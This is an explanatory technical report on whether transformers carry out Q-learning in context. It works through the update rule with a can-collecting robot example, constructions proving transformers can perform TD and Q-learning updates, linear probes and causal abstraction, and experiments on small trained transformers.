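# Do transformers carry out Q-learning internally, and what can linear probes show about it?

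## Background: Q-learning, learning in context, and reading a network's activations

Q-learning is an algorithm that learns by trial and error how much reward each action will bring in the long run. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989, and it is now a standard method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents adjust their behaviour based on the rewards they receive. In its simplest form, Q-learning keeps a table with one number for each combination of situation and action, and updates one entry after each step.

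A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models, is not built with such a table. Yet some transformers improve at an unfamiliar task as their input fills with a record of earlier attempts, even though their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. One possible explanation is that the network runs Q-learning in its activations, the temporary values it computes between input and output. If so, the activations may contain the quantities that Q-learning uses, and researchers can look for them by fitting simple regressions to the activations.

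### The Q-learning rule

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s'. The probability of each next state depends only on s and a. For example, a robot collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and a flat battery gives a reward of −3 because someone has to rescue the robot. Searching on a low battery may bring a can now but lead to a rescue later, so the immediate reward alone doesn't measure how good an action is.

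The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, with distant rewards counting for less. This total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps after the next one counts for about 35% of its full value. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and the agent is a myopic learner. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the estimated discounted sum of future rewards from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards.

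This sum has a convenient structure. The total from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the total from the next state on. An agent can therefore improve its estimate for one state by borrowing its estimate for the next, without waiting to see how everything turns out. The term for this is bootstrapping, and Q-learning does it with the rule

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

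where the maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the robot searches with a high battery, finds one can and ends up with a low battery. Its table holds 0.5 for searching on a high battery, and the best entry for a low battery is 2. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 the parts of the rule come out as follows.

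| Part | Expression | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | Q(s,a) | 0.5 |
| Reward | r | 1 |
| Bootstrapped value | γ max Q(s',a') | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Bellman target | r + γ max Q(s',a') | 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 |
| Temporal-difference (TD) error | target − current value | 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3 |
| Bellman update | α × TD error | 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.46 |
| New value | current value + update | 0.5 + 0.46 = 0.96 |

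Every other entry in the table stays the same. Because the learning rate is small, finding one can by luck changes the estimate only slightly. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the true values of the best possible behaviour.

Papers differ in how they name and write this rule. Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, use "Bellman update" for both the whole rule and the amount it adds, which is 0.46 here. Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, write the rule as a weighted average of the old value and the target, (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a')]. This gives the same answer, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.96, but without calculating the TD error. This matters when searching a network for the TD error, because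 two programs can keep identical tables even if only one of them ever computes the TD error, which is 2.3 here.

### Q-learning's neighbours

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A learning agent has to try some actions that look inferior to find out whether they are better than they look, so a common policy is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one occasionally. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it learns the values of one policy, which always takes the best action, from experience that a different policy produced. The maximum in the update rule makes this possible. As Mo and colleagues point out, the target does not depend on the action the agent takes next, so even a poor policy can supply useful experience if it covers enough states and actions.

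SARSA, the closest relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next. If the robot explores here and picks an action worth 1 instead of 2, SARSA's target is 1.9 and its new value is 0.78, while Q-learning still gives 0.96. When the next action is the best one, the two rules give the same update.

TD policy evaluation estimates how much reward each state leads to under a given policy, without improving the policy. Its update rule, V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s') − V(s)], contains no maximum and does not compare actions. Mo and colleagues stress that the maximum in Q-learning requires much more of a network, which must compare the possible next actions, choose one, and use that choice to compute the target.

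A model-based planner learns which states and rewards tend to follow which actions, then computes Q-values from that model, often by applying the Q-learning rule to imagined transitions. With plenty of experience, its values can end up the same as those of Q-learning, but they differ more at the start. After the first visit to a goal, a planner can work out the value of the whole path that leads there, whereas Q-learning, which learns only from real transitions, carries the goal's value back one state at a time. The myopic learner is simpler than all of these. It uses γ = 0, so its target is just the reward of 1, and its new value for the robot's search is 0.6.

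### Learning in the weights and learning in the activations

Researchers have often used Q-learning to train neural networks. The DQN agent, for example, learned to play Atari games by adjusting its network's weights with a form of Q-learning as it played. In-context reinforcement learning instead involves two learning processes. The outer process is training, in which gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce error across many tasks. The inner process begins after training ends. The network receives a new task and a growing record of states, actions and rewards (its context), and its choices improve even though its weights no longer change. The question in this report is whether the inner process involves Q-learning.

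*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the usual hypothesis, that the trained network implements "some (known or unknown) RL algorithm in its forward pass" (one run of the network from input to output). Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) give the main argument for it in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They tested a transformer with fixed weights on 300 randomly generated policy evaluation tasks and found that the average error of its value estimates fell as the context grew. The tasks had different true values, so the weights could not have stored the answers. This is a good argument that the network carries out some learning process, but a much weaker one for any particular process. SARSA, planning and plain averaging of rewards would also do better with more data, and so would a network that only identified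 which of several familiar kinds of task it was given.

There are two main kinds of outer process. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to imitate a reinforcement-learning algorithm. One example is algorithm distillation, which *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as training on the recorded progress of such an algorithm. In reinforcement pretraining, the network is trained to earn reward, or estimate it well, on many tasks, without a prescribed method. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore asks how weights trained this way make learning in the forward pass possible, and why an ordinary training algorithm should arrive at such weights.

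*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) states that algorithmic behaviour in context "is expected" after supervised pretraining, since the training imitates a learning procedure. This is reasonable as a claim about behaviour, but the training usually imitates only the algorithm's actions. It does not directly train the network to keep a Q-table or compute TD errors, so a network that has learned to pick the same actions as Q-learning may compute them in another way.

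With the weights fixed, whatever the inner process has learned must be in the input or the activations. The network could have the full history in its input and recompute everything at each step. That takes memory in proportion to the number of steps T, and Anand and colleagues note that rereading the history at every step takes total work in proportion to T². Alternatively, the network could carry a compact summary from step to step and revise it. Their transformers carry the summary in context tokens, which are continuous vectors that serve as memory. For Q-learning, the natural summary is the Q-table. The difference affects where one should look, because a network that carries a summary needs something like a table in a known place, while a network with the whole history in its input may never assemble one.

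### Attention, the residual stream and linear probes

A transformer turns its input into a sequence of tokens, each with a position, and represents every token by a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a reinforcement-learning task, one token might stand for a state, the next for an action and the next for a reward. The vectors then pass through a stack of attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention layer moves information between positions. For each position, it scores every position it may draw on, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of information from those positions. An MLP works on each position separately and can compute nonlinear functions of the vector there.

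Neither kind of layer overwrites the vector. Each one adds its output to it:

new vector = old vector + output of the layer

The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a collection of articles on the inner workings of transformers, describes every layer as reading from this stream through one linear projection and adding its output back through another. Because contributions add up, one vector can hold several quantities, each along its own direction. Suppose u₁, u₂ and u₃ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the residual stream at some position is 0.5u₁ + 1u₂ + 1.8u₃. A later layer can recover the robot's current value, 0.5, by taking the dot product with u₁. The dot products with u₂ and u₃ give the reward, 1, and the bootstrapped value, 1.8. The explicit constructions that prove a transformer can perform a Q-learning update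 rely on storing and retrieving quantities in this way.

In a trained network nobody knows the directions beforehand, and a linear probe is a way to search for them. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activation vector h at a chosen layer and position, and calculates separately the quantity y that the algorithm would have at that point, say the bootstrapped value. An ordinary linear regression then finds the weights w and the constant b for which w·h + b comes closest to y. The network itself stays frozen throughout. The probe's quality shows on inputs that played no part in the fit, and the common measure is

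R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of y from its mean)

If the bootstrapped value has a variance of 4 and the probe's mean squared error is 1, R² is 0.75, so the probe accounts for three quarters of the variance. A probe that always predicted the mean would score 0, and on new data a bad probe can score below 0.

The probe is restricted to linear regression because a sufficiently powerful decoder could take the raw history from the activations and run Q-learning itself, so its success would be little evidence about what the network computes. A linear probe can do little more than a layer does when it reads from the residual stream, but it can still do some arithmetic. In the example above, the dot product with u₂ + u₃ − u₁ is 1 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 2.3, which is the TD error, even though no layer has done the subtraction.

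### What "implements Q-learning" can mean

The statement that a transformer implements Q-learning can express three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that, given the same history, the network makes the same choices or produces the same values as Q-learning would. Wang and colleagues mention here the universal approximation theorem, by which a wide enough network can approximate any function as closely as desired. The theorem concerns only inputs and outputs, not how the network gets from one to the other. Matching outputs may not even distinguish Q-learning from similar algorithms. If actions affect only the immediate reward and not the next state, the myopic learner soon prefers the same actions as Q-learning does.

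A stronger claim is that the residual stream contains the algorithm's intermediate quantities: a current value, a bootstrapped value and perhaps a TD error. Linear probes test for this. But a probe can succeed when only the ingredients of a quantity are present, as it did when it assembled the TD error from u₁, u₂ and u₃. Even a quantity that some layer does compute may not affect anything downstream. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that probing relies only on correlation, so a probe can succeed on a representation "with no causal role in network behavior".

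The strongest claim is that the network computes these quantities and uses them in the algorithm's order. For this to be true, the network must form the bootstrapped value from the values of the next state, combine it with the reward and the current value, and use the result to determine later choices. The theory of causal abstraction makes this claim precise. It represents the algorithm as a graph in which inputs feed intermediate variables and these feed the outputs, and the network as a much larger graph of the same type (*Parasite Features*, 2026). *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) then pairs each variable of the algorithm with a set of variables in the network and a map from the values of that set to the values of the algorithm's variable. The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network only if the two agree under intervention as well as in normal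 operation, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes as having "the same counterfactual behavior".

In the robot example, setting the bootstrapped value in the Q-learning rule to 0 and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the new value from 0.96 to 0.6. If a direction in the network's activations functions as the bootstrapped value, then setting the activation along that direction to whatever encodes 0 must lower the new value by the same amount, and must change later choices wherever the difference between 0.96 and 0.6 would change them. Intervening on a direction that merely correlates with the bootstrapped value would not have these effects.

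Such a verdict always depends on the pairing. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) notes that the translation for inputs and outputs is known in advance, because it follows from how people train and use the network, but researchers have to discover the translation for intermediate variables and verify it by experiment. The worry about powerful decoders also applies here, since a very flexible translation could itself compute part of the algorithm.

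The verdict also depends on how finely one divides the algorithm. Anand and colleagues define exact implementation at the level of the whole Q-table. Let z be the learner's state (here, the table), x its current input and ξ the feedback that follows. A function G produces the learner's prediction from z and x, and a function U produces its next state from z, x and ξ. The network, with fixed weights θ, has counterparts G_θ and U_θ, and it implements the learner exactly if there is an encoding Φ of tables into context tokens for which

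G_θ(Φ(z), x) = G(z, x) and U_θ(Φ(z), x, ξ) = Φ(U(z, x, ξ))

Under these equations, the network predicts from the encoded table what the learner predicts from the real one, and updating the encoded table gives the encoding of the updated table. This is a demanding standard because the network must contain the table and use it both to make predictions and to compute the updated table. But the equations don't specify how the network computes each update. A network could satisfy both by using the weighted-average form of the rule, without ever representing a TD error. Mo and colleagues make a stronger claim about the transformer they construct, writing that its internal computation "mirrors the decomposition of the algorithm itself".

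Whether a particular transformer carries out Q-learning therefore involves three questions. The first is whether its choices follow Q-learning, with the right discount, more closely than they follow SARSA, a planner or a myopic learner. The second is whether its activations encode the current value, the bootstrapped value and the Bellman update, in addition to the reward, which is already in the input. The third is whether changing one of these quantities inside the network alters its later behaviour as the Q-learning rule requires. Linear probes directly test only the second. Their results can still be evidence for one algorithm over another, because a myopic learner has no use for a bootstrapped value, and a high R² for that quantity would be a little surprising in one. A low R² is harder to interpret, since the network might encode the value nonlinearly or at a position where nobody fitted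 a probe.

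## Proofs that a transformer can carry out a Q-learning update

It helps to know whether a transformer can run Q-learning, and what its activations would contain if it did, before looking for Q-learning in a trained network. Several groups have answered the first question by choosing every weight by hand and proving that the resulting network computes the algorithm. The first such proofs covered planning and policy evaluation, and two papers from 2026 extend them to Q-learning.

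### Earlier constructions for planning and policy evaluation

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, constructed a transformer that runs a slightly softened version of UCB-VI, a model-based planner. UCB-VI uses counts to estimate where each action leads, adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, and computes values backwards from the last step of an episode. For tasks with H steps per episode, S states and A actions, the network has 2H + 8 layers, so 10-step episodes require 28 layers. The length of its vectors and its number of attention heads grow at most in proportion to HS²A. Given the same history, the network outputs exactly the same action probabilities as the softened planner.

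Wang and colleagues built a simpler network for TD policy evaluation. They describe each state s by a vector of features φ(s) and estimate its value as the dot product w·φ(s), so learning means adjusting the weight vector w. If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, w is a table of values. The input has one column per transition, which holds the features of the state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward. A last column holds the state whose value the network should estimate.

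Their attention is linear, meaning that it uses the raw scores as weights and skips the softmax. Each layer changes only the bottom entry of each column. In a transition's column this entry starts as the reward r, and working through the matrices shows that after l layers it equals

r + γw_l·φ(s') − w_l·φ(s)

This is the TD error under w_l, the weight vector produced by starting at zero and running l rounds of TD learning on the whole context. The last column accumulates the value estimate with its sign reversed. Each layer performs one round of learning, so the 15-layer network that Wang and colleagues tested performs 15. The activations don't contain w_l itself, so someone probing this network would find a TD error at every past transition but no table of values.

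Q-learning also needs the maximum over next actions, which the two constructions from 2026 handle differently.

### Two layers that update a Q-table

Anand and colleagues give the more literal construction, in which the network has an explicit Q-table. Each vector in their transformer has four separate blocks. One identifies the token, one marks its position, and two serve as scratch space. Every state s has its own direction u_s in the scratch space, and these directions are perpendicular and of length 1. For each action a, one context token holds that action's column of the table:

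c_a = Q(s₁,a)u₁ + Q(s₂,a)u₂ + …

Suppose the can-collecting robot has only two actions, searching and waiting, and the following Q-table.

| Battery | Search | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Low | 1 | 2 |

The context token for searching is then 0.5u_high + 1u_low, and the one for waiting is 0.8u_high + 2u_low. As before, the robot searches on a high battery, finds one can and ends up with a low battery. α is still 0.2 and γ is still 0.9. After the context tokens, the input lists the state, the action and the reward. It then pairs the new state with each possible next action (the candidates), and ends with a selection token, the chosen action and an update token. Including a few markers, the input has 15 tokens.

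In layer 1, attention gathers what each action token needs. Two heads (separate attention operations within one layer) copy the identities of the two preceding tokens into its scratch space. This marks the action taken with "high" and the two candidates with "low". A third head fetches the whole column for that action from its context token. The MLP then picks out the entry for the marked state, which requires multiplying each entry x by an indicator e that is 1 for the marked state and 0 for the others. ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise, can do this exactly:

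ex = ReLU(x − C(1 − e)) − ReLU(−x − C(1 − e))

With e = 1 the right-hand side is x, and with e = 0 both terms are 0 as long as x lies between −C and C. Anand and colleagues set C to 2R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest absolute value a reward can have. For the robot, the rescue penalty makes R equal to 3, so C is 60.

In layer 2, the update token gathers the inputs to the update rule. One head scores the candidates by their Q-values and, if attention is perfectly sharp, copies only the largest. A second head copies the current value and the marker for the visited state, and a third copies the reward. The MLP computes the Bellman update and uses the same gate to write it along the direction of the visited state. A fixed linear map then keeps only the update token's components along the state directions and adds them to the context token of the action taken.

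| Step | Place | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | Action taken (search) | "high"; 0.5u_high + 1u_low |
| Layer 1 attention | Candidate search | "low"; 0.5u_high + 1u_low |
| Layer 1 attention | Candidate wait | "low"; 0.8u_high + 2u_low |
| Layer 1 MLP | The same three tokens | 0.5, 1 and 2 |
| Layer 2 attention | Update token | "high"; current value 0.5, maximum 2, reward 1 |
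| Layer 2 MLP | Update token | 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.5) = 0.46, along u_high |
| Write-back | Context token for search | 0.96u_high + 1u_low |

The new entry is 0.96, as the Q-learning rule requires, and the other three entries don't change. The rest of the proof shows by induction that if the context tokens hold the correct table before a step, they hold the correctly updated table after it. The entries also never exceed R/(1 − γ) in absolute value, which keeps the ReLU gate exact.

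The trace also gives predictions for linear probes. After layer 1 the scratch space of the update token is still empty, so a probe there would find none of the quantities. After layer 2 it holds

0.46u_high + 2u_next + 0.5u_curr + 1u_r

where the last three directions belong to the best next value, the current value and the reward. The network stores the best next value without the discount, 2 instead of 1.8, but a constant factor makes no difference to a probe's R². More awkwardly, a probe for the Bellman update would already succeed perfectly just before the layer 2 MLP runs, because all three ingredients are present by then.

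Anand and colleagues also ran one network with these weights, built for up to 8 states and 4 actions, on 252 random tasks of 500 steps each. It used ordinary softmax attention instead of perfectly sharp attention. At the softest of three settings for the maximum, no decoded Q-value was off by more than 0.00019, and the greedy action matched that of Q-learning at every step.

### A soft maximum and a batch of transitions

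Ordinary attention cannot take an exact maximum, because softmax gives every position it may draw on some weight. Mo and colleagues build this into the algorithm. Their transformer has two attention layers and no MLPs, and it runs what they call soft Q-learning. Q-values are again dot products, Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), with features that now describe a state and an action together. The network receives w and a batch of n transitions, and computes

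w_new = w + (α/n) Σᵢ φᵢ [rᵢ + γw·φ̄ᵢ − w·φᵢ]

Here φᵢ is the feature vector of the state and action in transition i, and φ̄ᵢ is an average of the feature vectors of the possible next actions. Each next action a' has a Boltzmann weight proportional to exp(Q(s',a')/τ), where the temperature τ sets how strongly the average favours the best action.

In layer 1, each transition's token attends to the tokens for its own possible next actions. Each action's score is its Q-value divided by τ, so softmax produces exactly the Boltzmann weights, and the token receives φ̄ᵢ. In layer 2, which uses linear attention, a query token holding w attends to all the transitions. Its score for transition i is the TD error, the bracket in the formula above, and the transition's value vector is αφᵢ. The weighted sum is therefore the whole batch update, which the residual connection adds to w.

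For the robot's single transition, the candidates are worth 1 and 2, and the temperature has the following effect.

| Temperature τ | Weight on waiting | Soft maximum | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.731 | 0.912 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 1.881 | 0.939 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 1.993 | 0.959 |
| Limit at 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.960 |

Mo and colleagues prove that the error disappears exponentially as τ falls. If every next state has a single best action, the distance between the soft update and the ordinary one is at most

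2αγB_qB_φ(m − 1)e^(−Δ/τ)

where m is the number of actions, B_q bounds the Q-values, B_φ bounds the length of the feature vectors, and Δ is the smallest gap between a best action and its runner-up. In the example at τ = 0.2 the bound is about 0.005, and the actual error is 0.001.

When two actions have nearly equal values, the soft maximum gives substantial weight to the worse one, but this changes the result little because the values are so close. If waiting were worth 2 and searching 1.9, the weight on waiting at τ = 0.2 would be only 62%, yet the soft maximum would be 1.962. Anand and colleagues show that, whatever the gap, the soft maximum falls short of the true one by at most (m − 1)τ/e, where m is the number of actions and e ≈ 2.718. For two actions at τ = 0.2, this bound is 0.074.

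The temperature also affects which algorithm the network runs. An agent that picks its next action with Boltzmann probabilities should expect a Boltzmann average of the next values. A variant of SARSA that averages over the next action would use the same target for such an agent. At a very high temperature, the target is the plain average of 1 and 2, the new value is 0.87, and the network in effect evaluates a random policy. As the temperature approaches zero, the target approaches the maximum, as in Q-learning. Anand and colleagues warn that softening the attention head that finds the maximum, in order to make the agent explore, also changes the learning target. Exploration needs a separate head with its own temperature.

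In the construction by Mo and colleagues, a transition's token in the residual stream contains φᵢ, φ̄ᵢ, rᵢ and w, but neither w·φᵢ nor w·φ̄ᵢ, which arise only inside the layer 2 attention score. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of a vector's entries, so it cannot compute these products. Across tasks with different w, a single probe on these tokens would recover the reward exactly, but the current value, bootstrapped value and TD error at best approximately. Fitting a separate probe for each state and action would recover the current value, since in the tabular case it is then one fixed entry of w, but would still not recover the bootstrapped value or TD error exactly. So a network can provably carry out a softened Q-learning update even when the obvious linear probes fail to recover most of the update's parts exactly.

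### What the proofs take for granted

The four constructions differ in how much of the work they leave to the network.

| Construction | Algorithm | Layers | What the input supplies | Where the TD error appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Soft UCB-VI planning | 2H + 8 | The history | The algorithm has none |
| Wang and colleagues | TD policy evaluation | One per round of learning | Transitions and a query state | In each transition's column |
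| Anand and colleagues | Tabular Q-learning | 2 | The Q-table, one transition, all next actions | At the update token, multiplied by α |
| Mo and colleagues | Soft Q-learning on a batch | 2 | Current weights, n transitions, all next actions | Only as an attention score |

The theorem of Anand and colleagues assumes perfectly sharp attention, but their numerical runs show that ordinary softmax comes very close. The theorem also assumes perpendicular directions, but they found that linear independence is enough, provided the network reads each quantity in a way that cancels the overlap with the others. If it just takes the dot product with each direction, errors feed back through the context tokens, and the Q-values end up off by more than 4. Random noise in the residual stream causes errors in proportion to its size. With a standard deviation of 0.001 at every step, the Q-values were off by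 0.28 after 500 steps, but the greedy action still agreed with that of Q-learning at least 99.3% of the time, so near-perfect agreement in actions does not show that the Q-values are accurate.

Other assumptions matter more. The construction by Anand and colleagues leaves out LayerNorm, which most transformers use to rescale a vector before passing it to a layer. With LayerNorm, the size of every stored quantity would depend on the others in the same vector. The construction also fixes the learning rate α and the discount in the weights, so the network can't shrink α over time, as the standard convergence guarantee for Q-learning requires. Wang and colleagues and Mo and colleagues use linear attention, and Lin and colleagues replace softmax with a ReLU, whereas ordinary language models use softmax attention.

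The input format simplifies the task most, because both Q-learning constructions receive a list of every possible next action, already matched to the right next state. Mo and colleagues also use a hand-made mask that lets each transition's token attend only to its own candidate next actions. In Anand and colleagues' construction, a procedure outside the network decides which context token receives the update. A transformer that reads a plain record of states, actions and rewards would have to do all this matching itself.

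Both networks start from a current estimate that someone supplies or that an earlier pass produced. They need only two layers because each pass performs only one update. Anand and colleagues carry the context tokens forward between passes, so their network does run Q-learning over a whole episode. The theorem of Mo and colleagues covers a single batch update, in which every TD error uses the same old weights. With n = 20 and α = 0.2, one visit to a state and action moves the corresponding entry by only 1% of its TD error. Stacking copies of the two layers would not by itself give several updates, because the transition tokens would still hold the old w. Neither proof shows a transformer building a Q-table from raw history within one forward pass, which is what many people mean by in-context Q-learning.

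### Many weight settings, one update

Mo and colleagues show that a large family of different weights computes exactly the same update, so comparing a trained network's weight matrices with theirs entry by entry is the wrong way to check whether the network matches their construction.

The simplest free choice is a scale factor c, which can be any nonzero number. Layer 2 can multiply its attention scores by c and divide the information it draws from each transition by c. With c = 1 and the ordinary maximum, the robot's transition gets a score of 2.3, which the network multiplies by 0.2. With c = −10, the score is −23 and the multiplier is −0.02. The product is 0.46 in both cases, but the second network's "TD error" has the wrong sign and is ten times as large.

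A second freedom concerns how layer 1 writes down the average φ̄. It can write Lφ̄ for any invertible matrix L, as long as layer 2 applies the inverse transpose of L to w:

(Lφ̄)·(L⁻ᵀw) = φ̄·w

The product is the same for every L. Layer 1 can add a multiple of the next-state features to the slot for the reward. In the robot's case, that slot might hold 6 instead of 1, and layer 2 would then subtract the extra 5. Further terms cancel in the same way.

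Mo and colleagues reduce the construction to six blocks of weights, all of which the network needs if every other weight is zero. Even then, L and c remain free. For a task with 9 states and 4 actions, the feature vectors have 36 entries, so the equivalent settings form a family with 36² + 1 = 1,297 dimensions. All settings in the family satisfy the same relations. For example, the matrix that scores next actions must be the identity divided by τ, and the two places where L appears must cancel. Anyone inspecting a network's weights should therefore test these relations rather than whether particular entries match.

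This kind of variation has little effect on linear probes. Across the whole family, the activations at a transition's token after layer 1 are an invertible linear transformation of φ, φ̄, r and w, so a regression with enough data finds different coefficients but reaches the same R². Differences between constructions matter more. Probes would find the Bellman update at the update token in the network of Anand and colleagues and TD errors spread over the past transitions in that of Wang and colleagues, but they would miss most of the computation in that of Mo and colleagues. A negative result is therefore evidence against one layout at one position, and a researcher who wants to rule out Q-learning has to consider other layouts and positions.

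### Why a possible network need not be the trained one

All these theorems state that suitable weights exist. Training searches a huge space of weights for any setting that gives a low loss, and that space also includes weights that implement many other algorithms. Wang and colleagues point out that their architecture can also implement the residual gradient method, a relative of TD that adjusts the next state's estimate as well as the current state's. Mo and colleagues cite similar constructions for SARSA. The existence of suitable weights is therefore no better evidence that a trained model runs Q-learning than that it runs planning or SARSA.

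Lin and colleagues prove a result about how trained transformers behave. They assume that the available transformers include one that closely approximates the algorithm to be imitated. Given enough data, the transformer that best fits the training examples then produces nearly the same action probabilities as that algorithm. The theorem doesn't depend on how the network computes those probabilities, and it applies to the best fit, which gradient descent may not find. Their analysis also shows that the training data determine which algorithm the transformer imitates. A transformer trained by algorithm distillation imitates the learning algorithm, while one trained on the optimal action for each task imitates Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one given the history.

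Wang and colleagues criticise the construction of Lin and colleagues as "overly complicated" and note the lack of evidence that any pretraining produces it. The same caution applies to simpler constructions until someone examines a trained network. In *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train transformers to predict Q-learning targets and prove that a suitable network exists, but they state explicitly that the proof does not guarantee that gradient-based training will find it. They also distinguish their training target from what the forward pass computes, since a network can learn to output good Q-values without its attention layers performing Bellman updates.

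The proofs show that two layers are enough to carry out a Q-learning update on small tabular tasks with a helpful input format, so lack of capacity cannot explain a failure to find Q-learning in a trained network of that kind. Anand and colleagues leave open the theoretical question of whether gradient descent reaches such weights, but experiments on small networks can test this directly.

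## Small trained transformers whose weights can be read

Several groups have tested whether gradient descent finds weights like these by training very small transformers and comparing the trained matrices with a known solution. Each network has only one or two layers with their own weights and takes its input in a fixed layout, so every block of a matrix has an identifiable function. If the trained weights match the known solution, the network runs the solution's algorithm on any input in the same format.

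How much a match reveals about Q-learning depends on the training signal. Some of the networks were trained only to predict the value of a state, by any method, while others were trained to reproduce the exact result of an update rule and had to learn how to compute it.

### TD learning from value targets

Wang and colleagues trained transformers on random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem in which an agent moves along a row of states under a fixed policy. Each task had its own transition probabilities, rewards and state features. The network received a series of transitions and a query state, and output an estimate of that state's value.

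The training signal was the TD error of this output, calculated from the next reward and the network's own estimate for the next state. This signal does not specify what the intermediate layers should compute.

The network had three layers of linear attention that shared the same weights, so training set only two 9 × 9 matrices, P and Q, and could change all 162 entries. P determines what a layer writes into each column of the input, and Q determines how strongly each column draws on the others. After training on 4,000 tasks, P had one large entry, which updates the bottom entry of each column. Q had two large diagonal blocks, and everything else was near zero. This pattern, averaged over 30 training runs, is the solution for batch TD up to a scale factor.

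The same architecture can also run the residual gradient method, which needs the same P but a different Q. Leaving out a last row and column of zeros, the two solutions are

TD: Q = [−I, I; 0, 0]

Residual gradient: Q = [−I, I; I, −I]

where I is the identity matrix and the semicolon starts a new row of blocks. The lower blocks stayed near zero in training, so the network had learned TD and not its close relative.

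In-context TD emerged only when both the transition probabilities and the features varied across tasks, presumably because the weights could otherwise store part of the answer.

The learned pattern also depended on depth. A one-layer network learned a simpler Q without the block for next-state features, because the value estimates start at zero. In the first round of TD learning, the current and bootstrapped values are therefore both zero, and the TD error is just the reward. This makes a one-layer network behave like a myopic learner. Bootstrapping can matter only from the second layer on, and networks with two, three and four layers all learned the full pattern. Wang and colleagues report the same overall conclusion for layers with separate weights, for softmax attention, and for tasks based on CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart.

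### Why training might arrive at TD

Wang and colleagues proved that if training brings a one-layer network's weights into a certain set, they stay there on average. The proof does not show that training reaches this set, and the set also contains weights that don't implement TD. With only one layer, TD does not yet bootstrap.

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* covers deep networks whose layers all share the same weights. In its theorems, the input lists every state once, with its reward and the expected features of the next state. With the TD weights, the network's output converges to the true value as the number of layers L grows. The next question is whether these weights are a global minimiser of the training loss, meaning no other weights give a lower loss.

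The loss is the size of the average weight update that training would make. Each update is the TD error of the output times the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. With the TD weights, the expected TD error is at most γ^L times the largest reward, where L is the number of layers. For γ = 0.9 and 30 layers, that is about 4% of the largest reward. The gradient grows no faster than roughly L². Since γ^L shrinks faster than L² grows, the loss approaches 0, its lowest possible value, as the network gets deeper.

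The theorem shows that TD is a global minimiser of the loss, but possibly one of many. Any network that outputs the exact value of every state would have an expected TD error of 0, and therefore the same loss, whatever method it used. The proof explains why training can settle at the TD weights, but not why it would settle there rather than at weights that implement another accurate method.

Experiments in the same paper give more evidence about that preference. They trained a 30-layer network on 20,000 tasks per run, with 20 runs for each of two training signals. The first signal was the TD error, and the second was Monte Carlo, which uses the discounted sum of rewards over the next 200 steps as its target, with no bootstrapping. Both produced the TD weights, with some noise. The Monte Carlo result is more informative because the network learned to bootstrap in its forward pass even though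 its training targets did not use bootstrapping, so the algorithm it learned was not a copy of the one that trained it. The architecture may have helped, since a stack of identical linear-attention layers is well suited to repeating a simple linear update.

A related paper, *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, studies a model that repeats the TD update across generated tokens instead of layers. A single linear-attention layer generates the tokens one at a time, and each new token holds the value weights after one more round of batch TD. The paper proves that the layer parameters needed for this are again a global minimiser of a TD-based loss, and reports that they emerge in training.

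### Softmax attention

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, extended the analysis to softmax attention. Their algorithm updates each state's value by a weighted average of the TD errors in the context, with more weight on transitions that start from states with similar features. The network keeps each transition's reward, discounted next value and current value in three separate rows, where a linear probe could read them directly.

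The transformer had three layers that shared weights, and the training signal was again the TD error of its value estimate. It was trained on 3,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, in five runs. The learned weights were positive for the reward and the discounted next value and negative for the current value, as in the TD error. Attention first became concentrated on transitions from the same state, and the TD signs appeared only once it was fairly concentrated.

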